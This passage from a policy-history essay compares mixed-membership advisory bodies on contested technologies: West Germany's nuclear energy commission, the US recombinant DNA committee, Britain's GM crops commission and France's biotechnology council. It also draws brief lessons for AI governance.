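The commission printed the dissent about its own future directly after the majority's text, and gave the same three politicians eight pages for their assessment of the paths. (France's High Council for Biotechnologies later withheld a dissent from publication.) Readers could see that Stavenhagen and the others rejected the assumption of a shrinking population as inadmissible, although they had approved the description that contained it. In the unanimous vote, they had accepted the four paths as a fair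 picture of the debate without believing in all four.

Until parliament had two further studies, the majority declined to say whether the Kalkar reactor should run. One would review research on "Bethe-Tait" accidents, in which a breeder's core melts, collapses and releases a violent burst of energy. The other would compare the breeder's risks with those of a modern pressurised water reactor, the type already common in West Germany. The CDU/CSU members accepted the first study but wanted the second to analyse the breeder's risks without the comparison. This small change could have greatly affected the result, because a reactor may look acceptable when examined alone and still be more dangerous than the ones a country already has.

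### The opposition's challenge

On 5 September 1980, a month before the election, CDU/CSU members of parliament put 23 written questions to the government under the title *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung zum Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergiepolitik“* (Lenzer, Pfeifer and colleagues, 1980). The questioners included all three of the commission's CDU/CSU members, one of whom was its deputy chairman. They asked whether the government shared the view of the commission's minority that the paths with the most energy saving were of informational value only.

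Some of the questions were campaign material, such as the suggestion that heavy energy saving would lead to a planned economy. Others were hard to answer. Saving that much energy requires investment, and Lenzer and colleagues asked where the money would come from if growth stayed low and people consumed as much as before. They pointed out that power stations take so long to plan that waiting until 1990 was itself a decision. They also predicted that the comparative study of the breeder would delay the project so much that the foreign partners might withdraw, which would amount to giving up the reactor while claiming to keep the option open.

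The government's side later conceded the point about costs. In December 1981 the research committee of the new Bundestag, where the SPD and FDP still had a majority, reported on the commission's work. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1981) praises the paths as a way to clarify long-term alternatives, but says they needed a fuller account of jobs, financing and energy prices, and that the commission had run out of time to consider costs.

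Later events partly supported each side. The CDU/CSU members were right that immigration would keep the population from shrinking to 50 million. But they had called path 1 the most realistic, and on that path energy use would have risen by about half between 1978 and 2000. West Germany used roughly as much energy in 1990 as in 1978.

The committee also turned the commission's ideas into a long list of requests to the government, some unanimous and others opposed by the CDU/CSU. Many were modest, such as a request for figures that would let shoppers compare the energy use of household appliances. Two extended the principle of mixed membership. The committee wanted the government to appoint qualified people to its permanent reactor safety and radiation protection commissions regardless of their attitude to nuclear power. It also asked for a study of very strong energy saving that would include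 both supporters and sceptics of saving.

### How citizens judged the paths

The commission had described the paths without asking the public to choose one. A team at the nuclear research centre in Jülich asked the public a few years later. *Sozialverträglichkeit unterschiedlicher Energiesysteme* (Renn, Albrecht-Lohmar et al., 1986) summarises the project, which began in 1982 at the suggestion of the research ministry. Häfele was one of its leaders. The team treated a path as socially compatible if people could live with it without feeling it seriously violated their values.

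The researchers first interviewed representatives of organisations ranging from the federation of German industry to environmental groups, and drew up a "value tree" for each of nine organisations, showing what it wanted from an energy system. The nine largely agreed on the main values but differed over how much each one mattered and what counted as serving it. For example, one group saw the high energy density of nuclear fuel as a sign of efficiency, while another saw it as a measure of danger. The team combined the trees into a list of criteria and had experts rate the four paths on them, including a panel of 18 specialists who rated the social and political effects.

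About 500 citizens in seven towns then took part in 24 "planning cells", a form of public deliberation invented by Peter Dienel, a professor in Wuppertal. The organisers chose them at random and freed them from work for four days. The participants studied the likely consequences of each path, heard experts argue for and against, discussed what they had learned and gave their verdicts.

The citizens rejected both extremes, paths 1 and 4. The researchers concluded that each would offend too many people for a compromise to form around it, but that most groups could accept path 2 or path 3 on certain conditions. Path 2 would need a convincing solution for nuclear waste and only moderate growth in nuclear power, while path 3 would need continued prosperity and no heavy interference with what consumers could buy. The citizens were almost equally divided between these two paths, so their deliberation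 did not settle whether to have nuclear power.

Even the narrower choice warrants caution. People shown four options arranged from one extreme to the other tend to prefer the middle, and a different set of paths might have had a different middle. Renn and colleagues found that whichever camp was stronger in a planning cell tended to win over the undecided, so chance in the selection of participants affected the outcome. They acknowledge that the sample was not representative, since few people can spare four days. The project was based at a nuclear laboratory, which might raise suspicions, but its findings gave nuclear power no clear advantage.

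The predictions about how people would react to a phase-out were more useful to a government than the ranking. The researchers found hardly any militant supporters of nuclear power, so they expected few demonstrations. But they warned that a phase-out could still cause quiet resentment and discourage investment if people saw it as a surrender to a rebellious minority.

### The breeder and the commission's influence

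The Bundestag set up a second commission in 1981, against the earlier advice of the CDU/CSU members, and the breeder reactor dominated its work. The commission received two contradictory analyses of the reactor's risks, one from the country's established reactor safety organisation and one from a group of critical scientists. In 1982 a majority of the commission nevertheless recommended that parliament let the reactor run. By then the SPD-FDP coalition had collapsed or was about to, and in December the Bundestag, with a new CDU/CSU-led majority, dropped its reservation. The commission ended with the early election of March 1983.

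The Kalkar reactor was largely complete by 1985 but never ran. The SPD government of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where it was built, refused to issue the final licences, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 hardened opposition. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after about seven billion marks had been spent on it.

The first commission had little to do with this outcome. Its request for more studies postponed parliament's decision, as the opposition had predicted, but construction continued in the meantime and parliament eventually decided in the reactor's favour. The state government, which could withhold a licence, had more effect on Kalkar than the two commissions, which could only advise.

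The commission's plan for nuclear power as a whole did not work out either. The Bundestag made no major decision on it in 1990. In 2000 Germany had a little over 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, about half the figure for path 2, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. That outcome is closer to path 3 than most supporters would have thought possible in 1980, but Chernobyl, the rise of the Green Party and the 2011 Fukushima accident are more obvious causes than the commission's report.

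A more defensible claim is that the commission made a phase-out a respectable subject for official discussion. Supporters of a phase-out could already cite studies from their own side, but after 1980 they could also cite a path whose assumptions Häfele, the breeder's best-known advocate, had helped to check. The Jülich team could then present that path to ordinary citizens on equal terms with the others. Nobody measured the members' or the public's opinions before and after, so it is unknown how many minds this changed.

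## The US committee on recombinant DNA

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974. Neither the RAC nor West Germany's commission could make decisions, but only the RAC had leverage over the people it advised, because scientists who broke the rules it drafted could lose their grants. The RAC began as a committee of scientists. When the government added members of the public in 1978, some of the biologists who had originally asked for the committee protested.

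Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s researchers in California found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Joining DNA like this makes it possible to give a bacterium the human gene for insulin, so that the bacterium produces it. But the usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain might escape and spread a toxin, resistance to antibiotics or genes from a tumour virus. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had put off an experiment of this kind in 1971 after a colleague objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The letter also called for an international conference and asked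 the NIH, which funds much of the country's medical research, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg drew up the final list of about 150 participants, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed to resume work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Science for the People, a group that kept watch on science, demanded in an open letter that the public take part in the decision, but the participants never formally discussed it. The RAC met for the first time right after the conference and adopted its statement as interim rules.

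### How advice became a rule

The committee spent most of 1975 writing permanent guidelines. Most letters about its first draft called it too lax, so a subcommittee wrote another, and in December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The chairman, Hans Stetten, then telephoned Fredrickson to say that the country had its rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls learning much later that Stetten had returned from the call dejected and told the others that the director wanted a public hearing.

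The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the procedure the NIH adopted in 1978 for changing them. The NIH published each proposed change at least 30 days before the committee met. The committee discussed the proposal and any comments on it in public, then voted on a recommendation to the NIH director, who made the decision.

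The NIH director could reject anything the RAC recommended, and even an accepted recommendation did not become law. But the NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of this research, and the NIH required the researchers it funded to follow the guidelines. Other federal agencies soon did the same. By 1997, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997), an institution that took any NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all its work in the field, including projects that somebody else paid for.

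In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, describes the consequences in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. A group of NIH employees found that Cline had violated both the guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and, for three years, his chance of getting new ones. The RAC neither investigated the case nor chose the punishment, but its advice had helped to create the rules he broke.

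Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, but most did. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly also voluntarily sent the committee their plans for large-scale production. They may have preferred this to a law, since members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, none of which passed.

The link to funding also made mistakes harder to correct. Fredrickson admits that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, but the NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set the research back by two or three years at most. If the guidelines had been only suggestions, laboratories would probably have dropped the unnecessary ones sooner, and perhaps some useful ones too.

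### The public members

By 1977 the research had organised opponents, including the environmental group Friends of the Earth, which went to court to stop all of it. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* traces the public's distrust to the record of earlier technologies, such as nuclear power and industrial chemicals called PCBs, and to growing disagreement among experts. A second, broader NIH committee gave the director non-scientific views, but the RAC still consisted of scientists.

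In 1978 the NIH proposed to relax the guidelines. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, had the department's chief lawyer hold a hearing on the proposal in September. Officials then reviewed 170 letters and held special meetings with environmentalists. The result looks like a bargain in which the biologists got new guidelines that exempted many experiments and the critics got a broader committee. On 29 December, 14 new members joined the RAC, six of them non-biologists. The secretary also took over the NIH director's power to appoint members.

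Johnson sorts the new members by profession, not by opinion, and a lawyer or politician can be as enthusiastic about genetic engineering as a biologist, so the newcomers were not necessarily critics. The most prominent non-scientist, the former congressman Ray Thornton, later became chairman and took a moderate line. Walters writes that people came to see the enlarged committee as broadly representative of public opinion on the research, but this is an insider's impression. The RAC is therefore better evidence about adding laypeople to a committee of experts than about adding declared opponents, whom the balance requirement in US law does not explicitly mention.

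Berg and several other scientists protested the change. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that laypeople would not understand the complex scientific issues. The worry was reasonable, since members had to judge questions such as whether a weakened laboratory strain could survive outside the laboratory.

But the scientists had gaps in their own knowledge, and an all-scientist committee made the kind of error that Berg expected from laypeople. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal epidemics, asked one panel which of its members had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Fredrickson thought that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines should have consulted specialists in infection, who knew better how unlikely K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was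 to become an epidemic germ.

The rules loosened quickly after the new members joined. Members who were too confused or frightened to follow the evidence would presumably have resisted this. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the safety requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 percent of all studies used. It relaxed the guidelines again in November, and in July 1981, after a vote by the RAC, it exempted research with K-12 altogether. Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained by the beginning of 1979 that the committee was becoming "ponderous", but the new members had only just arrived.

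Some of the scientists wanted to go further. In April 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, another of the Asilomar organisers, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Some of the organisers wanted to abolish the RAC. That autumn the committee drafted its own voluntary code. Susan Gottesman, who had led a working group on the question, then offered an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee chose her alternative in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and the acting NIH director accepted the recommendation.

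Johnson gives the total but not the names, so it is unclear whether the lay members voted as a group. They may have followed the scientists they trusted most, but they still had to choose which scientists to trust, since Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, and Gottesman were on opposite sides. Laypeople can make that choice without being able to run the experiments. The outcome was a sensible compromise because it kept a way to enforce the rules while dropping most of the restrictions that experience had shown to be unnecessary.

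### From laboratory safety to gene therapy

By 1982 the laboratory research had proved generally safe, and the RAC was running out of work. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that a presidential commission on bioethics had suggested the committee might review plans to transfer genes into human patients, and that the RAC gradually took on this new work. A working group under Walters wrote a set of questions for researchers to answer about each trial.

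The committee was now advising on a particular experiment by a named team, which needed the NIH director's approval to begin. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, an account by one of the researchers, describes an early plan to insert a foreign gene into cancer patients. The RAC split over the plan in 1988. The NIH director, James Wyngaarden, could have approved the trial anyway but said in October that he wanted a unanimous recommendation. The researchers supplied more data, and in December the committee voted 13–0 in favour, with one abstention. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed the experiment, then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate. The suit delayed the trial by several more months, until the NIH settled, and the first patient was treated in May 1989.

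Wyngaarden asked for unanimity, which gave each member something close to a veto, although the committee's formal role was only to advise. An official who fears blame may well prefer to wait until nobody objects. That helps both a dissenter who has noticed a real danger and one who would never agree to any trial, so a committee with determined critics might have blocked gene therapy for years.

The committee could also delay research without being unanimous. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) records that in June 1994 the members deferred a trial of a melanoma vaccine because the researchers had not tested its toxicity well enough or shown that it had a biological effect. The committee demanded a completely new submission, and the researchers sent a revised plan seven months later.

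### The loss of the approval role

Gene therapy trials also needed permission from the FDA, which had legal authority over them. In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed to leave approval to the FDA, abolish the RAC and replace its 25 members with a committee of six to ten. Varmus thought the NIH was duplicating the FDA's work, and worried that people took the NIH's approval of a trial's safety as an endorsement of its science, even when the trial was badly designed.

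NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) counts the responses by group. Of the 61 that addressed abolition, 20 supported it and 41 opposed it.

| Who responded | For abolishing the RAC | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8 | 4 |
| Academia | 5 | 15 |
| Present and former RAC members | 3 | 10 |
| Patient groups | 0 | 6 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 4 |

The figures cover only people who chose to write in, so they do not measure general public opinion, but they do show who valued the committee. No patient organisation supported abolition, even though the committee delayed treatments. Opponents of the plan said that the RAC's public discussions maintained confidence in the research. The FDA, by contrast, reviewed applications in private and did not routinely consider ethics.

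Varmus gave way in November under pressure from Congress and bioethics advocates, as BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise* reported at the time. The RAC would survive with 15 members and continue to discuss novel trials in public, but it would no longer vote on whether they could proceed. Responses to the proposal to end its approval role had been almost evenly split, with 23 for and 24 against. All 11 industry responses that addressed the proposal were in favour. Some opponents warned that the FDA could ignore the committee's recommendations.

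The RAC accepted the new structure in December by 12 votes to none, with two abstentions. Its members tried to keep some influence by asking for replies to their recommendations. A motion that the FDA report how it had used the recommendations failed, but members voted 12 to 1 in favor of requiring researchers to explain in writing how they had responded to them. The new structure took effect in October 1997.

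Conditions attached to federal grants were also losing force, because companies were paying for a growing share of the research. Walters cites NIH figures showing that federal spending on health research roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled, from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. Such conditions would matter even less for frontier AI, which companies mostly finance themselves. A government that wanted advice on AI to have similar force would have to attach it to something else that companies need, such as a licence or a public contract.

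### The committee's successor

Researchers with NIH funding still had to submit their trials to the RAC. The committee received 50 to 100 a year and discussed about a fifth of them in public, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In 1999, the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a patient in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, brought closer scrutiny to the field, but the RAC did not regain its approval role.

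*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes the committee's later decline. In the early 2010s, a review chaired by Gostin concluded that only truly novel trials needed the RAC's attention. From 2016, local review boards decided which trials to refer to the committee, although the NIH director could also refer one. Only about 1 percent of trials qualified. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's trial reviews and replaced it with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which discussed new biotechnologies in general.

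NExTRAC had even less power over researchers, since no experiment depended on its opinion. It also had little control over its agenda. Under its charter, which appears in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, it addresses the areas on which the NIH requests advice. It published reports on gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population, and on the use of personal health data. But it never took up transplanting animal organs into people, which it had named as a possible topic at its first meeting.

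In May 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, told the members by email that the committee was ending. But in early September he signed NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025), which formally re-established NExTRAC and called its activities "in the public interest". On 29 September, at their last meeting, the members presented two years of work on involving the public in clinical research. According to another report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Bhattacharya praised the work for addressing a top priority, rebuilding public trust. In August 2026 the NIH's website still listed a chair, 13 members and a charter valid until September 2027.

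Trials depended on the RAC, which gave patients, companies and ethicists a reason to care about its future and may have helped it survive in 1996. Nothing depended on NExTRAC, but that may not explain its closure, because 2025 was an unusually bad year for advisory committees. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* counts 75 that the health department terminated that year, 49 of them at the NIH. A more influential committee might have been closed too, much as a British government had earlier closed its commission on genetically modified crops. Finch and Gostin want a new, better-funded body of scientists, ethicists and laypeople that deliberates continuously. They argue that it would be unlikely to slow research down, because it would only advise.

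## Britain's commission on genetically modified crops

The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC) advised the British government on genetically modified (GM) crops from 2000 to 2005. Unlike the RAC, it included declared supporters and opponents of the technology from the start. It had no leverage, however, because no farmer or company needed its approval. It persuaded the government to hold a national debate, and in November 2003 its members agreed on several ways to protect farmers who did not want GM crops nearby. The government closed the commission 17 months later.

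Breeders make GM crops by inserting genes in the laboratory, often so that the plant survives a weedkiller. As Joss explains in *Between Policy and Politics* (2005), few people in Britain argued about them until 1998. That year the supermarket chain Iceland banned "Frankenstein foods" from its own products, and a newspaper reported that GM potatoes had apparently harmed laboratory rats. Scientists disagreed about the potatoes, but the public already distrusted official reassurance about food because of "mad cow disease". Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained of public hysteria in 1999 and conceded a year later that there was legitimate cause for concern. By then a committee of MPs had criticised the regulatory system as fragmented and too narrow, and ministers had promised a new commission.

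### The remit and the members

According to Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, the government asked the commission in June 2000 for strategic advice on biotechnology in farming and the environment, including its ethics and public acceptability. Malcolm Grant, a professor of land economy at Cambridge, chaired it. An older scientific committee, which environmentalists considered too close to the industry, continued to judge whether each crop was safe to release. The commission's advice, unlike the scientific committee's, was not binding, and a committee of MPs criticised this weakness in 2001. The commission met in public around the country and published most of its minutes.

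Several of the 18 members had well-known positions. Roger Turner ran the British Society of Plant Breeders and chaired SCIMAC, an industry body that favoured GM crops. David Carmichael, a farmer, represented the National Farmers' Union on SCIMAC. Sue Mayer, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, was the clearest critic. Helen Browning was an organic farmer, so she had reason to worry about GM pollen. The deputy chair, Julie Hill, came from the environmental group Green Alliance. Others included a plant scientist, an expert on consumer affairs, a barrister and a former television presenter.

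Howard Slater of CropGen, a group that biotechnology companies funded to make the case for GM crops, welcomed the attention to consumers but doubted that such a disparate committee could work together, according to *GM adviser voices consumer concern* (2000), a report on the farming news site FWi.

### "Crops on Trial"

The commission's first major report was about the government's field trials, which compared GM maize, beet and oilseed rape with ordinary varieties to see how the different weedkillers affected farmland wildlife. Protesters had destroyed many of the crops. *Secrecy over GM crops attacked*, a press report that the campaign site GMWatch reposted, reports that a jury acquitted Lord Melchett, a former head of Greenpeace UK, and others of criminal damage for attacking GM maize. In May 2001 an outcry stopped a trial two miles from an organic research centre.

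The commission published "Crops on Trial" in September 2001. Its members agreed that the trials could not settle whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially, because the decision also raised ethical, economic and strategic questions. They wanted policy to "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist, rather than bury them", and called for a national debate. They also asked the government to work out how far apart GM and other crops should grow.

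The commission agreed on a debate relatively easily. Supporters of GM crops gave up little, since the trials would not finish until 2003, and opponents gained a platform. The commission could leave harder questions, such as who should pay if pollen spread to a neighbour's field, for a later report.

The government asked the commission to design the debate. In April 2002 the members proposed that the public choose the questions and that the debate take account of the trial results. They also wanted ministers to set out the legal limits on their decision and explain how they would use what people said. Ministers agreed to a debate, but promised only to take public opinion into account "as far as possible". They provided £250,000 of the £1 million requested, put a government communications agency in charge, and wanted the debate finished before the trials ended.

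Hagan reports in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that eleven outside advisers called the budget "derisory". After Grant complained on the radio and in the newspapers, the government doubled the budget and extended the deadline to July 2003. Publicity evidently gave the commission some bargaining power, but not enough to fix the most damaging fault, the timing of the trial results, which still came out in October, three months after the debate had ended.

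### How "GM Nation?" ran

Supporters and critics also shared control of the debate, called "GM Nation?". Grant chaired a steering board with six other members of the commission, the head of an industry association, and the director of Five Year Freeze, a coalition that wanted a moratorium.

In November 2002 the organisers held nine small workshops, eight with ordinary people and one with campaigners, to find out what the public wanted to discuss. They turned the results into 13 statements, such as "I would be happy to eat GM food", which people could accept or reject on a feedback form. The form also asked in what circumstances, if any, people would accept GM crops in Britain.

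The open debate lasted from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Around 20,000 people attended some 675 meetings of three kinds:

- six regional meetings with professional facilitators, which attracted about 1,000 people in total;
- about 40 meetings that county councils and other large organisations hosted;
- more than 600 local meetings, which churches, environmental groups, villagers and others organised themselves.

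At a regional meeting, participants watched a film, talked for about an hour in groups of eight to 12, and then reported to everyone else. A booklet presented arguments for and against GM crops without naming their sources, so readers could not tell a company's claim from a campaigner's. It arrived too late for most people to study it before the meeting.

Joss joined more than 150 people at a local meeting in Forest Row, a Sussex village. The war in Iraq had begun a few months earlier, and a farmer won loud applause for predicting that the government would ignore the public on GM crops as it had on the war. When the chairman tried to return to crops, people kept coming back to the comparison. Many wanted to discuss whether their views on the technology would make any difference.

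Grant's board expected the open meetings to attract people with strong views, so it also recruited 77 members of the public who had not been significantly involved in the controversy. They formed ten "narrow-but-deep" groups, each of which met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, they read about GM crops, talked to other people and kept diaries. They filled in the feedback form twice so the organisers could see whether their opinions had changed.

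### What people said, and which people

The public returned 36,553 forms, about half of them through the website. *GM crops?*, a British press report reposted by the Turkish radio station Açık Radyo, lists the main figures: 93 percent thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest, 84 percent thought it interfered with nature unacceptably, and 54 percent never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Only 2 percent would accept them in any circumstances.

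These percentages describe only the people who chose to send in forms. People who are angry about GM crops are more likely to spend a summer evening discussing them than people who are mildly in favour. Only a little over a third of participants at the regional meetings returned the form, which added to the self-selection. Some people may also have completed the online version more than once.

Independent researchers evaluated the debate without payment because the budget did not cover an evaluation. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) reports that they observed meetings, interviewed members of the steering board and commissioned a survey that put the statements from the feedback form to a representative sample. It concludes that participants in the debate were not particularly representative of the wider public and tended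 to be more negative about GM food.

For the survey reported in Ipsos' *GM Food*, interviewers questioned 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003. Of these, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and 39 percent did neither. The bias is not simply the difference between 54 and 36 percent, since opposing GM food is different from never wanting anyone to grow GM crops. But the large undecided group was almost absent from headlines about the debate.

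The survey did confirm some of the debate's findings. Among the representative sample, 85 percent thought too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, and 79 percent wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation, said in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) that the debate had been broadly right about these concerns but had probably overestimated outright opposition.

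The steering board also reported that people's attitudes hardened as they learned more. The open meetings cannot show this, because people who already disliked GM crops may have read more about them. The 77 recruits are better evidence because they answered twice, and they did become more sceptical. But they remained less hostile than participants in the open debate, and saw possible benefits such as cheaper food and new medicines. The sample was small, however, and nobody tested a similar group that had not taken part. Among the general public, opposition fell from 56 percent in February to 46 percent in June and 36 percent in the evaluators' survey, mostly because more people became neutral.

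The industry's Agriculture and Biotechnology Council said activists had hijacked the debate. Joss finds it patronising to invite the public to engage with a subject and then complain when the people who come are interested in it. Many participants he met were students, farmers, parents and pensioners, not professional campaigners. Levidow (2009), in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology*, adds that screening out activists leaves a "public" that knows little about the subject. The survey has a similar problem, since 60 percent of those interviewed said they were not well informed about GM food.

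Both sides have a point, but about different uses of a debate. Open meetings help officials discover objections they have missed, even when opponents outnumber supporters, but they don't reliably show how many people hold each opinion. The mistake was to publish percentages from the forms as though they measured national opinion, which gave the industry an easy reason to dismiss the whole exercise. Public consultations on AI that rely on whoever chooses to respond have the same weakness.

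Even so, Pidgeon (2004) reports in slides on the same survey that 77 percent of respondents thought debates like "GM Nation?" would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies.

### Coexistence and liability

The commission's next task, advising on "coexistence", was more divisive. Coexistence means growing GM and other crops in the same countryside without mixing them. Pollen and seeds travel, and supermarkets might refuse a harvest that contained GM material. The members had to recommend how to prevent mixing and who should pay if it happened.

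Mason (2003), in *UK faces big setback over GM crop rules*, reported that in September 2003 the commission's members disagreed so deeply about both questions that a minority was likely to publish its own report. A spokesman for the environment department, Defra, replied that ministers would still find clear advice on the different views helpful. This is a reasonable answer, since ministers can learn from a well-explained disagreement, but it also leaves them free to choose whichever side is more convenient.

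The report came out in November, and the members had agreed on more than Mason expected. They wanted laws to limit contamination, and compensation for farmers whose crops exceeded 0.9 percent GM material, the level at which European rules required a label. If GM crops went ahead, most members preferred to start on a fairly small scale, so that researchers could check whether the distances between fields were adequate. They also wanted the law changed so that whoever was responsible for damage to wild plants would pay to repair it. GMWatch's *Report warns of risks posed by GM crops* describes a scheme in which the Environment Agency could do the repairs and bill whoever was responsible.

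According to Greenpeace's *Coexistence and Liability* (2004), the commission's members split over whether to set a stricter limit than 0.9 percent for GM material in organic crops. Organic farmers wanted a much stricter one because their customers expected no GM material at all. But that would have required greater distances between fields, and in some areas might have left nowhere to plant GM crops. The members could therefore compromise on compensation, where the dispute was about money, but not on a limit that might decide whether GM crops had a future in Britain.

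Outside the commission, Friends of the Earth broadly welcomed the report in *Government’s GM advisor calls for new contamination and liability laws* (2003), but insisted that biotechnology companies be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless.

### What the government did with the advice

In February 2004, while ministers were still considering the report on coexistence, a newspaper published leaked documents in which environment secretary Margaret Beckett and officials discussed how to "wear public opposition down" with authoritative scientific argument. In March the government announced that it would allow GM crops case by case. It clarified its plans for coexistence that autumn in a reply to MPs, which is reproduced in SeedQuest's *U.K. Government reply to EFRA Committee's GM Planting Regime report* (2004).

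| Advice | Government response by the end of 2004 |
|---|---|
| Do not rely on the field trials alone | Commissioned a science review and an economic study |
| Hold a well-funded debate that can use the trial results | Held it on half the requested budget, before the results came out |
| From the debate: do not rush to grow GM crops | Allowed them in principle, case by case |
| Make legal rules for coexistence | Promised a code of practice with statutory backing |
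| Compensate farmers for contamination | Refused to underwrite a scheme, and planned to consult on other options |
| Stricter limit for organic crops (members divided) | Promised to explore it with interested groups |

The commission influenced policy more than the public debate did. The government adopted much of the commission's advice on coexistence, at least on paper, whereas Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had only a minor influence and no clear input into later policy. A committee of MPs had already called the debate "an opportunity missed", partly because of its budget, according to ePolitix's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003).

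European law is a partial excuse. GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*, another reposted press report, points out that the European Union decided whether to approve a crop, and Britain could overrule it only with new evidence of harm to health or the environment. Damage to wildlife in the field trials counted as such evidence, and by the end of 2003 the trials had ruled out spring-sown oilseed rape. Public dislike did not count, so the government had asked the public about a decision on which its opinion had little legal force. The commission had anticipated this problem and asked ministers to explain the legal limits before the debate began.

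MPs had little part in the decision on GM crops, although a body that only advises is supposed to leave decisions to elected politicians. In a Commons debate in May 2004, Andrew George complained that the House was discussing GM crops without a vote on the policy, long after the government had made its initial decision (Hansard, 2004).

### Why the commission closed

Officially, the commission closed after a routine review. Neil Williams, an independent reviewer, examined it under the Cabinet Office's normal guidance for public bodies. His main recommendation, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), was that the government wind up the commission by the end of the financial year. The minister thanked the members and promised to consult interested groups before deciding. According to the AEBC's archived website, the commission closed at the end of April 2005, after the review.

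Four weeks after the review appeared, Brown (2004) gave a different explanation in the Guardian article *Minister to abolish GM scrutiny body*. According to Brown, Beckett was hostile to the commission and wanted to abolish it because its demands for strict separation and compensation stood in the way of GM crops. Members had heard privately that it would close, but Defra insisted that no final decision had been made.

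Both accounts could be true, since a minister can welcome an independent recommendation for her own reasons. The review described the commission's relations with Defra as "strained" and those with its other sponsoring departments as good. Brown adds that the quarrels became so bitter that the commission sometimes excluded Defra officials from its meetings. This is good evidence of a feud, but Brown names no source for Beckett's motives, and nothing suggests that Williams recommended closure to silence the members.

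The commission also had less to obstruct than Brown's article implies. The government expected no commercial GM crops before 2008, so closing the commission in 2005 would not have led to earlier planting. Ministers could already ignore its advice, so closing it would at most have spared them further embarrassing reports.

The best reason for suspicion is that Williams's review, by Brown's account, also recommended replacing the commission with a similar body that had a wider remit, because European farm policy was shifting from maximum production towards social and environmental aims. Mayer warned that the government would be "failing the public again" if no other body took over the social, ethical and economic questions. In March 2005 Eva Novotny, writing for a group of about 600 scientists in *Abolition of the AEBC*, asked Beckett for a successor that would cover sustainable farming as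 a whole. The commission's website announces the closure but mentions no successor. If there was none, the government followed only the part of the review's advice that suited it, closing the commission without replacing it.

Brown also suggests that officials had long tolerated the commission and largely ignored it, partly because they assumed that people with such different opinions would never agree on anything. Grant then got the members to agree on three reports, although the one on coexistence left the organic limit unresolved. Mayer was still a member at the end of 2004, whereas critics on a similar French body later chose to leave. If Brown is right, the commission became a nuisance only once its members had learned to work together. A minister can dismiss a demand for compensation from GeneWatch more easily than one that the chairman of an industry body has also signed.

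## France's High Council for Biotechnologies

The High Council for Biotechnologies advised the French government on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) from 2009 to 2021. Like Britain's commission, it included declared supporters and opponents of GM crops, but it put organisations on one committee and scientists on another. In 2016 several critics left because the council had not published a scientist's dissent. They had not returned when the government closed the council five years later.

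### Two committees

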